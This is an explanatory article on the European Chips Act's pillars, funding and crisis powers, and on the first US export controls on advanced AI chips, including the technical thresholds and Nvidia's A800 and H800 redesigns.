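# The European Chips Act and government restrictions on access to advanced AI chips

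## How AI chips are made and how export law reaches them

The European Chips Act, a European Union (EU) law in force since 2023, supports chip production in Europe, monitors chip supply and provides emergency powers for a shortage. In October 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the law, the United States began restricting sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). It has since revised those restrictions several times, and some of its allies have adopted parts of them. Both policies concern the same product and often the same companies, but the EU law is meant to increase chipmaking in Europe, while the US restrictions are meant to keep the best chips from certain buyers. The United States also subsidises chip plants on its own soil.

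Chips, or semiconductors, are the world's third most traded commodity after oil and vehicles, with sales of $796 billion in 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service in *Chips act 2.0* (2026). AI chips are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models, and the computing power they supply is called compute. Training one large model can occupy tens of thousands of chips, and running finished models for millions of users takes even more compute.

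Governments have three main tools in chip policy. A subsidy pays part of the cost of a plant or design that a company would otherwise build elsewhere or not at all. Supply monitoring tracks capacity and weak points so that officials can see shortages coming. Denial of access, mostly through export controls, stops particular buyers from getting chips or the machines that make them. The Chips Act covers subsidies and monitoring, while denial rests on other laws. *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the European Commission's proposal to replace the act, lists export controls as a separate instrument. The tools' results are best judged separately, because a subsidised factory can run at full capacity without affecting a rival's access to chips, and refusing a licence adds nothing to Europe's capacity to make them.

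### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, released the H100 chip in 2022. It designs its chips and has other companies manufacture them. Its engineers laid out the H100's 80 billion transistors with design software that also comes mostly from US firms. AMD and Google, both American, design AI chips too, but Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which include the H100, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024).

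The design goes to a factory in Taiwan owned by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), where machines build up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. The critical step is lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern of each layer onto the wafer with light. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. The technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear quickly. Some analysts think a manufacturer could produce high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently.

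TSMC's position is nearly as strong. In 2020 it held about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung of South Korea held the rest. (The nanometre figure is the name of a generation of production technology. It no longer gives the size of features on the chip, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process.) Both this share and Nvidia's date from the early 2020s and will have changed since. Leading-edge capacity is still very expensive and slow to build, which is an obstacle for any new entrant.

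AI processors need fast access to data, so the H100 sits beside high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and Micron of the United States is the third large supplier. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces most US export controls, extended its rules to certain kinds of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one working component. TSMC does much of the advanced packaging for AI chips, and contractors that specialise in assembly and testing do the rest.

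Server makers then mount the finished chips, often eight to a system, for delivery to a data centre. An eight-chip H100 system draws 10.2 kilowatts. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud business would therefore need more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Few AI developers own such a cluster, and most rent time on chips that belong to a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business outside China. A developer can use an H100 for months without possessing it, which commentators soon identified as a gap in the first US chip controls.

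Europe's strongest position in this chain is lithography, where every maker of the most advanced chips depends on a Dutch supplier. Europe also does well in mainstream chips such as sensors, microcontrollers and power electronics. The European Commission describes the EU as almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips. It puts the EU's share of world chip production at under 10%.

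### Why chips look controllable

AI depends on chips, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are the easiest of these to govern. They begin with the importance of compute. The amount used to train notable AI models doubled roughly every six months from 2010, because developers found that more of it reliably produced more capable systems. They then cite four properties of the hardware.

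Large concentrations of AI chips are detectable because they sit in buildings the size of several football fields, which need permits, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. A published algorithm has neither property. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. US export law now makes the same distinction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, unclassified technology and software made freely available to the public generally fall outside the controls, as do algorithms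 that a researcher submits to a journal for publication, but chips have no such exemption.

Officials can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. (The US formula multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers involved.) Talent has no comparable measure, and civil liberties rightly limit government control over where researchers go and what they think about. The hardware also comes from few firms, so a government with influence over ASML, TSMC and Nvidia has influence over most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips.

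The argument is good, but it is stronger for some parts of the chain than for others. The evidence on detectability concerns data centres. Chips in a warehouse or on an aircraft are much harder to spot, and diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a user or place that the law does not allow, happens in such places. Even when a data centre is visible, an outsider cannot tell from a satellite image which jobs it runs, because most large ones hold general-purpose computers. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an owner could hide a facility underground, at extra cost, and that developers may learn to spread training across many sites or lower-grade chips.

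Hardware controls are also limited because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. Running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, so the controls constrain training and mass deployment much more than they constrain a small group with a stolen or freely released model. Chip production may also become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues list as a drawback of export controls that they give the target country a stronger incentive to build its own chip industry. If it did so, the controls would weaken one of the conditions that made them possible. Others reply that China was working towards independence in chips well before October 2022. Determining how much the controls have added to that effort requires evidence beyond the four properties.

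### How an export control works

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places, users or uses. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, an exporter must determine whether an item is subject to the regulations and, if so, whether the transaction needs a licence. Many items are subject to the regulations but need no licence.

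To find out whether an item needs a licence, the exporter looks it up in the Commerce Control List, where powerful AI chips come under the code 3A090. The answer then depends on the destination, the buyer and the purpose. End-user rules apply to the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations to which sellers may need a licence to supply even ordinary goods. End-use rules apply to the purpose, so a part that needs no licence for an office computer may need one for a supercomputer in China. A licence is an authorisation from BIS, while a licence exception is a standing permission that an exporter who meets its conditions may use without applying.

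The controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the country. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and changing its user or use within a country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a licence. A shipment that passes through a third country in transit counts as an export to its final destination.

However, an H100 made in Taiwan might never enter the United States. US jurisdiction covers everything on US territory and all US-origin items worldwide, and it reaches foreign-made goods in two ways. The first is based on content: a foreign product comes under the regulations when controlled US parts make up more than a set share of its value, known as the *de minimis* level. This level is 25% for most destinations, 10% for a few states under the strictest US restrictions, and zero for certain items, including some chipmaking machines.

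The other route, and the one that matters for AI chips, is the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's rules, a listed chip from abroad is subject to US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, even a testing machine, is itself the product of such technology. TSMC's factories use a great deal of American equipment. As of April 2026, the rule for advanced chips applied to destinations worldwide.

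BIS extends its jurisdiction further for chipmaking machines. A listed machine made in a foreign factory and bound for China or another country under a US arms embargo can come under US jurisdiction because of a single chip made in a plant that uses the relevant US equipment. Almost every modern machine contains a chip, and BIS tells exporters to treat a chip as a warning that the rule may apply. A machine under US jurisdiction does not always need a licence, because BIS exempts some of these shipments.

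Many of the rules depend on what the exporter knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials may infer when a company consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids learning them. In practice, the test is whether there are red flags, circumstances that should make a seller suspicious. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* gives examples such as a customer who offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance, a freight company as the final destination, or a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers. One red flag, aimed at chip factories, concerns orders from companies headquartered in China, among other places, for a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The H100 would easily meet that description.

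A seller who sees a red flag must inquire, and may go ahead if the answer explains it. Otherwise, the seller should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS. Telling sales staff not to ask is no defence. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor, and one employee's knowledge can count as the whole firm's. Where no red flag appears, the seller generally has no duty to check what the customer says. This keeps ordinary trade moving, but it also means that a buyer with a plausible business and paperwork in order may get controlled chips from a seller who has broken no rule.

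### Who decides in the European Union

National authorities in the European Union issue export licences for chips and chipmaking machines. They follow common rules set by *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) for dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An exporter applies in the member state where it is established, so ASML applies to the Dutch government. The licence is valid throughout the EU's customs territory. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end-user for up to two years, according to *Dual use export controls* on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. General authorisations let exporters send certain goods to partners such as Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States without applying for a licence.

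EU member states mostly share the same rules on which exports need a licence. They all apply one list, Annex I, which the Commission updates to follow decisions in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where supplier countries agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. An item outside the list can still need a licence if the national authority tells the exporter that it may be used for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or for military purposes in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. A member state's own law may also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

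In 2024 EU member states authorised dual-use trade worth €77.6 billion, about 3% of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world, and reported 487 refusals worth €0.2 billion, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). Equipment for making and testing chips accounted for 9% of the value under individual and general authorisations, and China was the largest destination, with 25%. Those percentages exclude global licences, which let one exporter supply several users or countries and make up nearly half the total value. The Commission has no precise breakdown for these licences. Refusals are also a poor measure of how much trade the rules prevent, because a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

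The international groups can be slow to agree, and in January 2024 the Commission proposed adding to the common list items that they had failed to settle. A member state may also control further items without waiting for the groups, for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Commission then publishes the national list. That list binds exporters in the country that adopted it. If the Netherlands adds a machine, a German exporter of the same machine needs a licence because of the Dutch list only if the German authorities tell it that the machine may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights.

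## What the European Chips Act provides (2022–2023)

The European Chips Act grew out of a chip shortage. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted international supply chains in 2020, and European manufacturers of cars, medical devices and many other goods could not get enough chips. Some factories closed. In parts of the EU, car production fell by a third in 2021, according to the European Commission's *Digital sovereignty* (2022), the press release that announced the act. The Library of Congress' *European Union* (2022) noted that the shortage also showed how much Europe relied on imported chips.

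Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, set out a chip strategy in her 2021 State of the Union speech, and the Commission published its proposal on 8 February 2022. It also recommended that member states start coordinating at once, before the law was ready. The Czech Senate objected on grounds of subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. The European Parliament voted on 11 July 2023 for a text it had already agreed informally with the Council, where national governments sit, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The two institutions signed the law on 13 September, and it took effect on 21 September 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Chips Act* (2023). Some writers therefore date the act to 2022, when it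 was proposed, and others to 2023, when it became law. Its formal name is Regulation (EU) 2023/1781, and as a regulation it applies in every member state without a national law.

The Commission based its plan for new factories on the view that the shortage was a symptom of "permanent and serious structural deficiencies" in Europe's supply chain, as it wrote in the proposal's opening recital (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)46*). The final law refers more mildly to long-lasting vulnerabilities. The Berlin think tank interface traced the 2020 shortages to outside shocks combined with features of the chip industry that kept it from adapting quickly. If that is right, a few more European factories might not have prevented the shortages, and the act's provisions on monitoring and emergencies matter at least as much as its subsidies.

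### Where the €43 billion comes from

The Commission presented the act as a plan worth more than €43 billion up to 2030, though most of that was not EU money. The figure combines public and private spending, which the European Parliament's *Strengthening EU chip capabilities* calls "policy-driven investment", and the Commission expected private companies to invest more on top. National governments were to supply much of the public part. According to a Commission text carried in WiredGov's *EU Chips Act*, they could spend €30 billion by 2030 on very large factories and on industrial projects supported by several countries.

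Much of the money was not new either. The European Commission's factsheet *European Chips Act* (2022) lists a little over €15 billion of the total as additional. The Commission also announced €11 billion for research, pilot lines and training, but according to The Stack's *EU Chips Act disappoints, with doubts over sources of €43 billion funding*, much of that came from earlier allocations, including €3.6 billion for a research partnership announced in November 2021.

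Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781* (2023) provides up to €3.3 billion from the EU budget for 2021–2027, about 8% of the headline figure. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, contributes €1.725 billion, and the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for digital infrastructure and skills, contributes €1.575 billion. Both programmes existed before the act, so the EU was mostly moving money it already had.

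The €3.3 billion had not all been found when Parliament voted. Parliament and the Council of the European Union agreed to reuse €75 million of research money from projects that had not gone ahead in full, and asked the Commission to look for another €50 million. National contributions add to the EU's share of the programme. When negotiators reached their deal in April 2023, Converge Digest reported €6.2 billion of public funds, including the €3.3 billion, in addition to €2.6 billion already planned for chip technologies.

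*Is the EU Chips Act the right approach?*, published by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, puts US support at $52 billion over five years and Chinese support at $150 billion over ten. The US figure is public money, while the EU's €43 billion includes private investment, so the EU total overstates the European effort by comparison.

The best-known goal was to double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The Commission warned that without rapid investment the share would fall below 5%. It also expected the market to grow, so doubling the share meant roughly quadrupling production. The 20% target belongs to a wider EU programme of digital goals, and no article of the act makes it binding. A recital mentions only "a growing global share in manufacturing".

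### Pillar I: from the laboratory to the factory

The act has three parts, which the Commission calls pillars. The first, the Chips for Europe Initiative, receives the €3.3 billion. It addresses a long-standing problem in the EU, which does excellent chip research but turns little of it into production.

Pilot lines have the largest technical role. They are small working production lines on which engineers test a new process or design before anyone pays for a full-scale factory. The act's annex lists the technologies they should cover, from a type of low-power chip at 10 to 7 nanometres to processes below 2 nanometres and advanced packaging. Large companies pay either market rates or cost plus a reasonable margin to use a line, while small companies and universities can get a discount or preferential access.

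The design platform is an online service that gives companies design software, libraries of existing components and a way to try out a chip virtually. According to the European Commission, it did not launch until November 2026. A European start-up could then use it to begin designing AI chips and have a contractor make them, as Nvidia does. Quantum chips, which process information using individual quantum systems, have separate pilot lines and design libraries.

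Competence centres connect users to these facilities. The act envisages at least one in each member state, where a small company can get training, technical advice and an introduction to the pilot lines. The Chips Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU, participating countries and industry, runs the pilot lines, the design platform and the quantum work, and selects the centres. Companies, research institutes and governments from at least three member states can also form a consortium with its own legal personality, which lets them apply for funding as a single body.

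The Chips Fund is a collective name for several activities, not a single fund. Under it, start-ups and growing companies can get loans or equity investment through existing channels, the European Innovation Council and the InvestEU programme. Pillar I does not pay for commercial factories, so a company that wants public money for one must seek it from its national government.

### Pillar II: a status for new factories

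EU treaties generally forbid state aid, meaning government subsidies that favour particular companies, if it distorts competition and affects trade between member states. The Commission can approve exceptions. The Chips Act leaves those rules in place and adds a legal status for factories that contribute to Europe's security of supply.

The status comes in two forms, which differ in business model. An Integrated Production Facility makes chips for its owner's business, and the owner may also design and sell them. An Open EU Foundry makes chips for unrelated customers, as TSMC does in Taiwan. Plants that make chipmaking equipment or its key components can also qualify as Integrated Production Facilities.

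Either kind must be a first-of-a-kind facility when its owner applies. The EU regulation defines this as a new or substantially upgraded plant whose process or product offers an innovation not yet substantively present in the EU, and which nobody has already committed to build there. The innovation can be a smaller production node, a new material, better security, lower energy use or more efficient chip packaging. Research or small-scale production of the same technology elsewhere in Europe does not necessarily disqualify a plant. Only novelty within the EU counts, so a process that is routine in Taiwan could pass. A plant does not have to produce leading-edge chips, so a factory making car components on a new material can qualify, as can an AI chip factory.

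The owner must then make four commitments:

- The plant must have a clear positive effect on the European chip industry beyond the company and the country concerned, for example by opening some capacity to start-ups or working with universities.
- The owner must keep investing in innovation in the EU.
- The owner must help to train skilled workers.
- The owner must give an assurance that no foreign government's public service obligations could stop the plant from filling emergency orders for Europe, and must tell the Commission if such an obligation arises.

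The last commitment matters because many potential investors are American or Asian. An Open EU Foundry that also makes its owner's chips must keep that work separate from its work for customers, so that the owner cannot learn a customer's designs.

The Commission consults the European Semiconductor Board, a body of member-state representatives that it chairs, and decides on the status within six months of a complete application. The application must include a business plan, proof that the company has run similar plants, and evidence that the host country is ready to support the project. It must also show how the company will protect trade secrets and keep sensitive new technology from leaking.

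In return, national authorities must handle the plant's permits as fast as the law allows. If national law has a category for projects of the highest national significance, the plant must be placed in it. Governments may also treat the plant as a matter of overriding public interest, which can help it obtain exceptions from EU rules on habitats and water if it meets the other conditions for them. The owner gets preferential access to the pilot lines. The owner's main obligation is to accept priority-rated orders in a crisis and fill them ahead of other contracts. If the Commission withdraws the plant's status because the owner has broken its commitments, the benefits end but this obligation continues for the full period originally set. This prevents a company from getting fast permits and then dropping the obligation.

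Facilities with the status receive subsidies only if a national government offers them and the Commission approves them case by case as state aid. The procedures for status and aid run in parallel, and a favourable decision in one does not determine the other. The act does not require facilities to have the status to receive aid. By November 2026 the Commission had approved aid in 21 first-of-a-kind cases, mostly for chips and equipment outside the AI market.

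### Pillar III: monitoring and emergency powers

In normal times, the third pillar relies on gathering information. The Commission maps the European chip industry, including its products, main customers, skills and dependence on foreign suppliers. It uses this map to draw up early warning indicators, such as unusual delivery times, sudden price rises or new export restrictions abroad, and reviews them at least every two years. Each member state identifies its key market actors, which are firms that many others rely on, that hold a large market share or that would be hard to replace.

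Companies supply this information voluntarily. The Commission can ask a chipmaker for its stock levels, but before a crisis it cannot fine the company for declining to answer. This limits what officials can learn, since a firm may be reluctant to disclose a bottleneck when customers could use the knowledge against it. The 2025 dispute over the Dutch-based chipmaker Nexperia was the first serious test of the arrangements.

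The act's compulsory powers apply only in the crisis stage, which the Council activates on a proposal from the Commission for renewable periods of up to 12 months. Activation requires a significant chip shortage caused by serious disruption in the supply chain or serious obstacles to trade in chips within the EU. The shortage must also prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products for a critical sector, to an extent that seriously harms how the sector functions. The act lists 13 critical sectors, including energy, transport, health, digital infrastructure and defence.

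The Commission then has three tools:

- **Information requests.** It can require companies along the supply chain to state what they can produce, how much, and what is holding them back. It may not demand information whose disclosure would harm a member state's national security.
- **Priority-rated orders.** It can require certain chipmakers to accept an order for a critical sector and put it first.
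- **Common purchasing.** If two or more member states ask, it can buy chips on behalf of all that wish to join. It can also finance production in exchange for a priority right to the output.

### From a first alert to a priority order

Suppose an Irish maker of patient monitors can no longer buy the microcontrollers that run them, and other device makers have the same problem. The company tells the Irish authority responsible for the Chips Act, or reports the disruption through the alert system the Commission has run since 2023. If the authority sees a risk of serious disruption, it must alert the Commission without undue delay.

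The Commission then calls an extraordinary meeting of the Semiconductor Board. It also contacts governments outside the EU that might help, and asks national authorities how well prepared the key market actors are. At this stage, member states can discuss buying chips together, and the Commission can bring chipmakers and device makers into the talks, but no one is required to sell anything.

If the shortage worsens, the Commission assesses whether it meets the test for a crisis. Health is a critical sector, and one of the act's recitals names medical and diagnostic equipment as an example of essential products. The Commission would need concrete evidence that hospitals could not get or repair equipment and that care was seriously affected. Higher prices or a few weeks' delay would probably not be enough. After consulting the Board, the Commission may propose that the Council activate the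 crisis stage. The Council decides by qualified majority, which normally takes at least 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so one government cannot block the decision alone.

Once the crisis stage is active, the Commission sends information requests to chipmakers to find out who could make the microcontrollers. It can fine a company up to €300,000, or €50,000 for a small or medium-sized enterprise, if the company deliberately or through gross negligence gives false or incomplete answers or misses the deadline. Even the higher fine is small for a chipmaker with billions in sales.

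If the answers point to a subsidised plant in Germany, the Commission can place a priority-rated order there only as a last resort. The Irish company, which would benefit from the order, must have been unable to avoid the shortage despite taking reasonable precautions, and the Commission may ask it for proof. The Commission must also consult the Board and hear from the German plant's operator. It may not issue the order if the plant cannot make the chip, lacks the capacity even after putting the order first, or would suffer unreasonable economic hardship.

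If the order goes ahead, the Commission sets a deadline and, where needed, specifies the product and quantity. The price must be fair and reasonable. The plant must give the order priority over its existing contracts, and its other customers cannot claim damages for delays that the order made unavoidable. If the plant deliberately refuses, the Commission can impose a penalty for each working day of up to 1.5% of the company's current daily turnover, or 0.5% for small and medium-sized firms. The company can defend itself before the Commission sets the penalty, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The order lapses when the crisis stage ends.

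The main weakness of this process is that the Commission can give priority orders to only a limited number of plants. It can give them to factories with one of the two special statuses and to companies that accepted the possibility when they took public support. A chipmaker in the EU that receives a priority order from a foreign government must tell the Commission, or risk a fine of up to €150,000. If the foreign order would badly affect a critical sector in Europe, the Commission can impose its own order on that company, whatever its status. It cannot give orders to chipmakers outside the EU, and it cannot use an order to obtain AI chips that no European plant is able to make.

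### What changed between proposal and law

The Commission had asked for broader powers. Its original proposal (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)46*) would have let it activate the crisis stage itself through a committee of member-state representatives, with a faster procedure for urgent cases. National governments moved that decision to the Council. Parliament and the Council also narrowed the definition of a crisis and gave companies more protection.

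| | Proposal of February 2022 | Law of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who activates the crisis stage | The Commission, through a committee procedure | The Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Maximum duration | None fixed in advance | 12 months, renewable |
| What counts as a crisis | A significant shortage that seriously delays or damages an important economic sector, or cuts off essential products for a critical sector | Only a shortage that cuts off essential products and seriously harms a critical sector |
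| Information requests in a crisis | The Commission must make them | The Commission may make them, within tighter limits |
| Objections to a priority order | The company can ask for a review | The Commission must hear the company first |
| Maximum fine for hiding a foreign order | €300,000 | €150,000, or €50,000 for smaller firms |

The change in the definition matters most in practice. The 2021 shortage, which closed car factories, could have met the test the Commission first proposed because the car industry is an important economic sector. Under the final law, lost car production alone would not be enough. Officials would have to show that the shortage was keeping essential products from a critical sector such as transport.

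The proposal covered only plants that make chips, but the law also covers chipmaking equipment, Europe's strongest field. Parliament and the Council added the six-month deadline for deciding a plant's status and a label for outstanding design centres. They also moved the main work of monitoring from member states to the Commission.

Compulsory urgent orders make chipmakers' other customers wait longer, and compulsory disclosure requires chipmakers to hand over commercial secrets about their capacity and bottlenecks. The final text includes several safeguards to address these burdens. Officials may use the information only for the purposes of the act, must keep it confidential, and may share it with foreign authorities only in aggregated form. Before sending a compulsory request, the Commission may consult a sample of companies on what it would be reasonable to ask.

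A more basic criticism was that priority orders might not work. *Governments' role in the global semiconductor value chain #3*, published by the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now called interface), examined how each crisis tool would work at different stages of production and found that the proposed priority orders and common purchasing took no account of how the chip industry operates. The concern is reasonable because chips for different devices are rarely interchangeable, production takes months, and a European factory may still depend on a plant in Asia for packaging. Allowing a factory to refuse work it cannot do protects the factory but does not supply the chips needed for the hospital's monitors.

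The paper also criticised the Commission for requiring nothing of the industries that buy chips. A carmaker or device maker that kept no stocks could expect the EU to rescue it. The final law partly corrects this by letting only buyers that have taken precautions benefit from a priority order.

### Keeping chips in Europe

The Chips Act itself does not restrict sales of any chips, including AI chips, but it connects to *Regulation (EU) 2015/479* (2015), an older law under which exports can be restricted during a shortage. Under Article 24 of the Chips Act, once the crisis stage is active, the Semiconductor Board may assess how protective measures would affect the European industry. It may also advise the Commission on whether the market situation amounts to a significant shortage of an essential product. Two recitals also mention this possibility. The power to act on that advice comes from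 the 2015 regulation.

Under that regulation, which covers all industrial and agricultural products, exports from the EU are unrestricted by default. If there is a shortage of an essential product, or a threat of one, the Commission can require exporters to obtain an authorisation before the product leaves the EU. It can act on its own initiative or at the request of a member state, and it must decide on such a request within five working days. A committee of national representatives takes part, but the Commission can act first in urgent cases. The measure takes effect immediately and can be limited to certain destinations or to exports from certain regions. It does not affect goods already on their way to the border.

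The first measure ends after six weeks unless longer-lasting measures are in place. The Commission has 12 working days after the first measure takes effect to decide whether they should follow. If it then limits quantities, it must take account of contracts that exporters signed earlier on normal terms and that a member state has reported to it. The Commission could use the 2015 regulation without the Chips Act or its crisis stage, though the act gives it a source of expert advice on chips.

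Officials had a precedent in mind from the pandemic, when the US government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private production, and held back vaccine supplies that Europe wanted. A Commission official told Fortune (2022) that Washington opened talks only after the EU threatened to block exports of vaccine ingredients that American producers needed. The official described chip export controls as a deterrent and a last resort. Fortune presented the restrictions as a condition for companies that take public money, but the 2015 regulation has no such limit, so a rule requiring authorisation to export a given type of chip could cover any exporter in the EU.

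Bruegel warned that the supply safeguards could turn into harmful protectionism. If the EU held back chips that other countries needed, those countries could hold back advanced chips, materials or software that Europe needed more.

Shortage measures and security controls can both require exporters to get permission and can both single out particular destinations, but they have different justifications. The EU can restrict exports under the 2015 regulation because its own hospitals or power grids lack an essential product, and allies may lose supplies as well as rivals. Once Europe has enough, the restriction is no longer justified. A control meant to deny a rival advanced technology is justified by what the buyer might do with it, however plentiful the product is at home. The Dutch government could refuse ASML a licence to send a machine to China on security grounds even if every chipmaker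 in Europe already had all the machines it wanted, but the shortage rules would then give the Commission no grounds to stop the sale.

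## The first US limits on AI chips (2022–2024)

US officials justified their first broad limits on AI chips by pointing to what China's government might do with the computing power. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security on 7 October, lists nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, autonomous military systems, radar jamming and the surveillance of Chinese citizens as possible uses. China had also announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

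BIS could already restrict sales to known military users. But China follows a strategy called military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research and industry. An exporter who sold processors to a Chinese university or cloud company was unlikely to find out how they would be used. BIS therefore set technical limits and required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded them, whoever the buyer was.

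The United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. In the *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), a briefing for companies, the official in charge of export administration said that the country now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. To keep a steady lead, officials would raise the limit on chips as technology improves. Under the new aim, they can leave it where it is, so that the chips China may buy fall further behind each year.

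Before the October rule appeared, BIS had sent letters telling particular US makers of chips and tools that they needed licences, and the rule made those requirements general law, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). Nvidia and AMD disclosed that their letters covered four chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Companies that build servers around those chips had received no letters, but the rule applied to them too.

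### A processing limit and a bandwidth limit

A chip needed a licence under the new code 3A090 only if it reached two limits at once. BIS set the limit for processing at 4,800, measured as the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The measure includes length because a chip can handle short numbers faster than long ones. A chip that performs 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers therefore scores the same as one that performs 300 TOPS on 16-bit numbers.

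The other limit was on how fast a chip could communicate. A chip reached it if it could exchange 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting transfers to and from ordinary memory. Large AI models train on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, so a fast chip with slow connections spends part of its time waiting.

Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 gives 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Multiplying that by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4% above the limit. The A100's NVLink connection, which joins it to neighbouring chips, runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have based both limits on this chip, which Nvidia had been selling since 2020.

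The H100 far exceeds them. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The rule counts only the "dense" rate, without sparsity. Lockwood, in technical notes on the H100, puts the dense rate at 1,978.9 trillion, and multiplying by 8 gives a score of about 15,800. The H100's NVLink runs at 900 gigabytes per second.

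BIS said it would normally refuse licences for these chips. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to them, so the limits covered chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. For 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, BIS extended its jurisdiction to a wider range of foreign-made goods.

Chips below the limits could still need a licence if the seller knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

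### Machines and people

A ban on buying chips would achieve less if Chinese factories could make their own, so the same rule restricted what those factories could get. BIS listed certain machines that only US companies made. It then went further and required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help to develop or produce chips at an advanced Chinese plant. Kendler gave the thresholds:

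- logic chips, which do calculations, with non-planar transistors (ones that rise above the surface of the silicon) at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 or more layers.

Exporters also needed a licence for many items if they knew that a plant made chips but could not find out how advanced the chips were, even if there were no red flags. BIS also restricted parts that Chinese companies would use to build their own chipmaking machines. Officials treated plants in China owned by companies from the US or allied countries more leniently, considering each licence application on its merits.

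Some equipment was outside US jurisdiction, such as foreign machines with little American content. BIS partly closed this gap by regulating "US persons": citizens, permanent residents, anyone physically in the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. They now needed a licence to ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese chip plant, or to facilitate its shipment, even if the equipment had no connection with the United States. For example, an American engineer employed in Shanghai could break US law by repairing a Japanese machine at such a plant without a licence.

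Companies complained that employers would stop hiring Americans, or would keep them out of ordinary business for fear of a violation. One commenter predicted that some engineers would give up their citizenship and keep working. BIS replied that people considering this should not assume they could come back to the United States. In 2023, BIS exempted clerical work and carrying out decisions that others had already approved.

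The equipment restrictions took effect the day BIS released the rule, the restrictions on people five days later, and the chip restrictions after two weeks. BIS did not ask for public comments first. It later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and stockpile parts. Until April 2023, however, it let companies keep using Chinese plants to assemble and test controlled chips for customers outside China.

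### The A800 and H800

Nvidia could sell a chip in China without a licence if it fell below just one of the two limits. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. Its processing score was still 4,992, but the rule did not apply because its bandwidth was too low. For the H800, introduced in 2023, Nvidia again kept the processing performance that matters for AI and reduced the connection speed, from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

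Slower connections between chips hinder training, but only to a limited extent. NVLink mostly connects chips within a server, and the network between servers is already much slower. Engineers can also rearrange the work so that chips exchange less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later trained a leading model on H800s.

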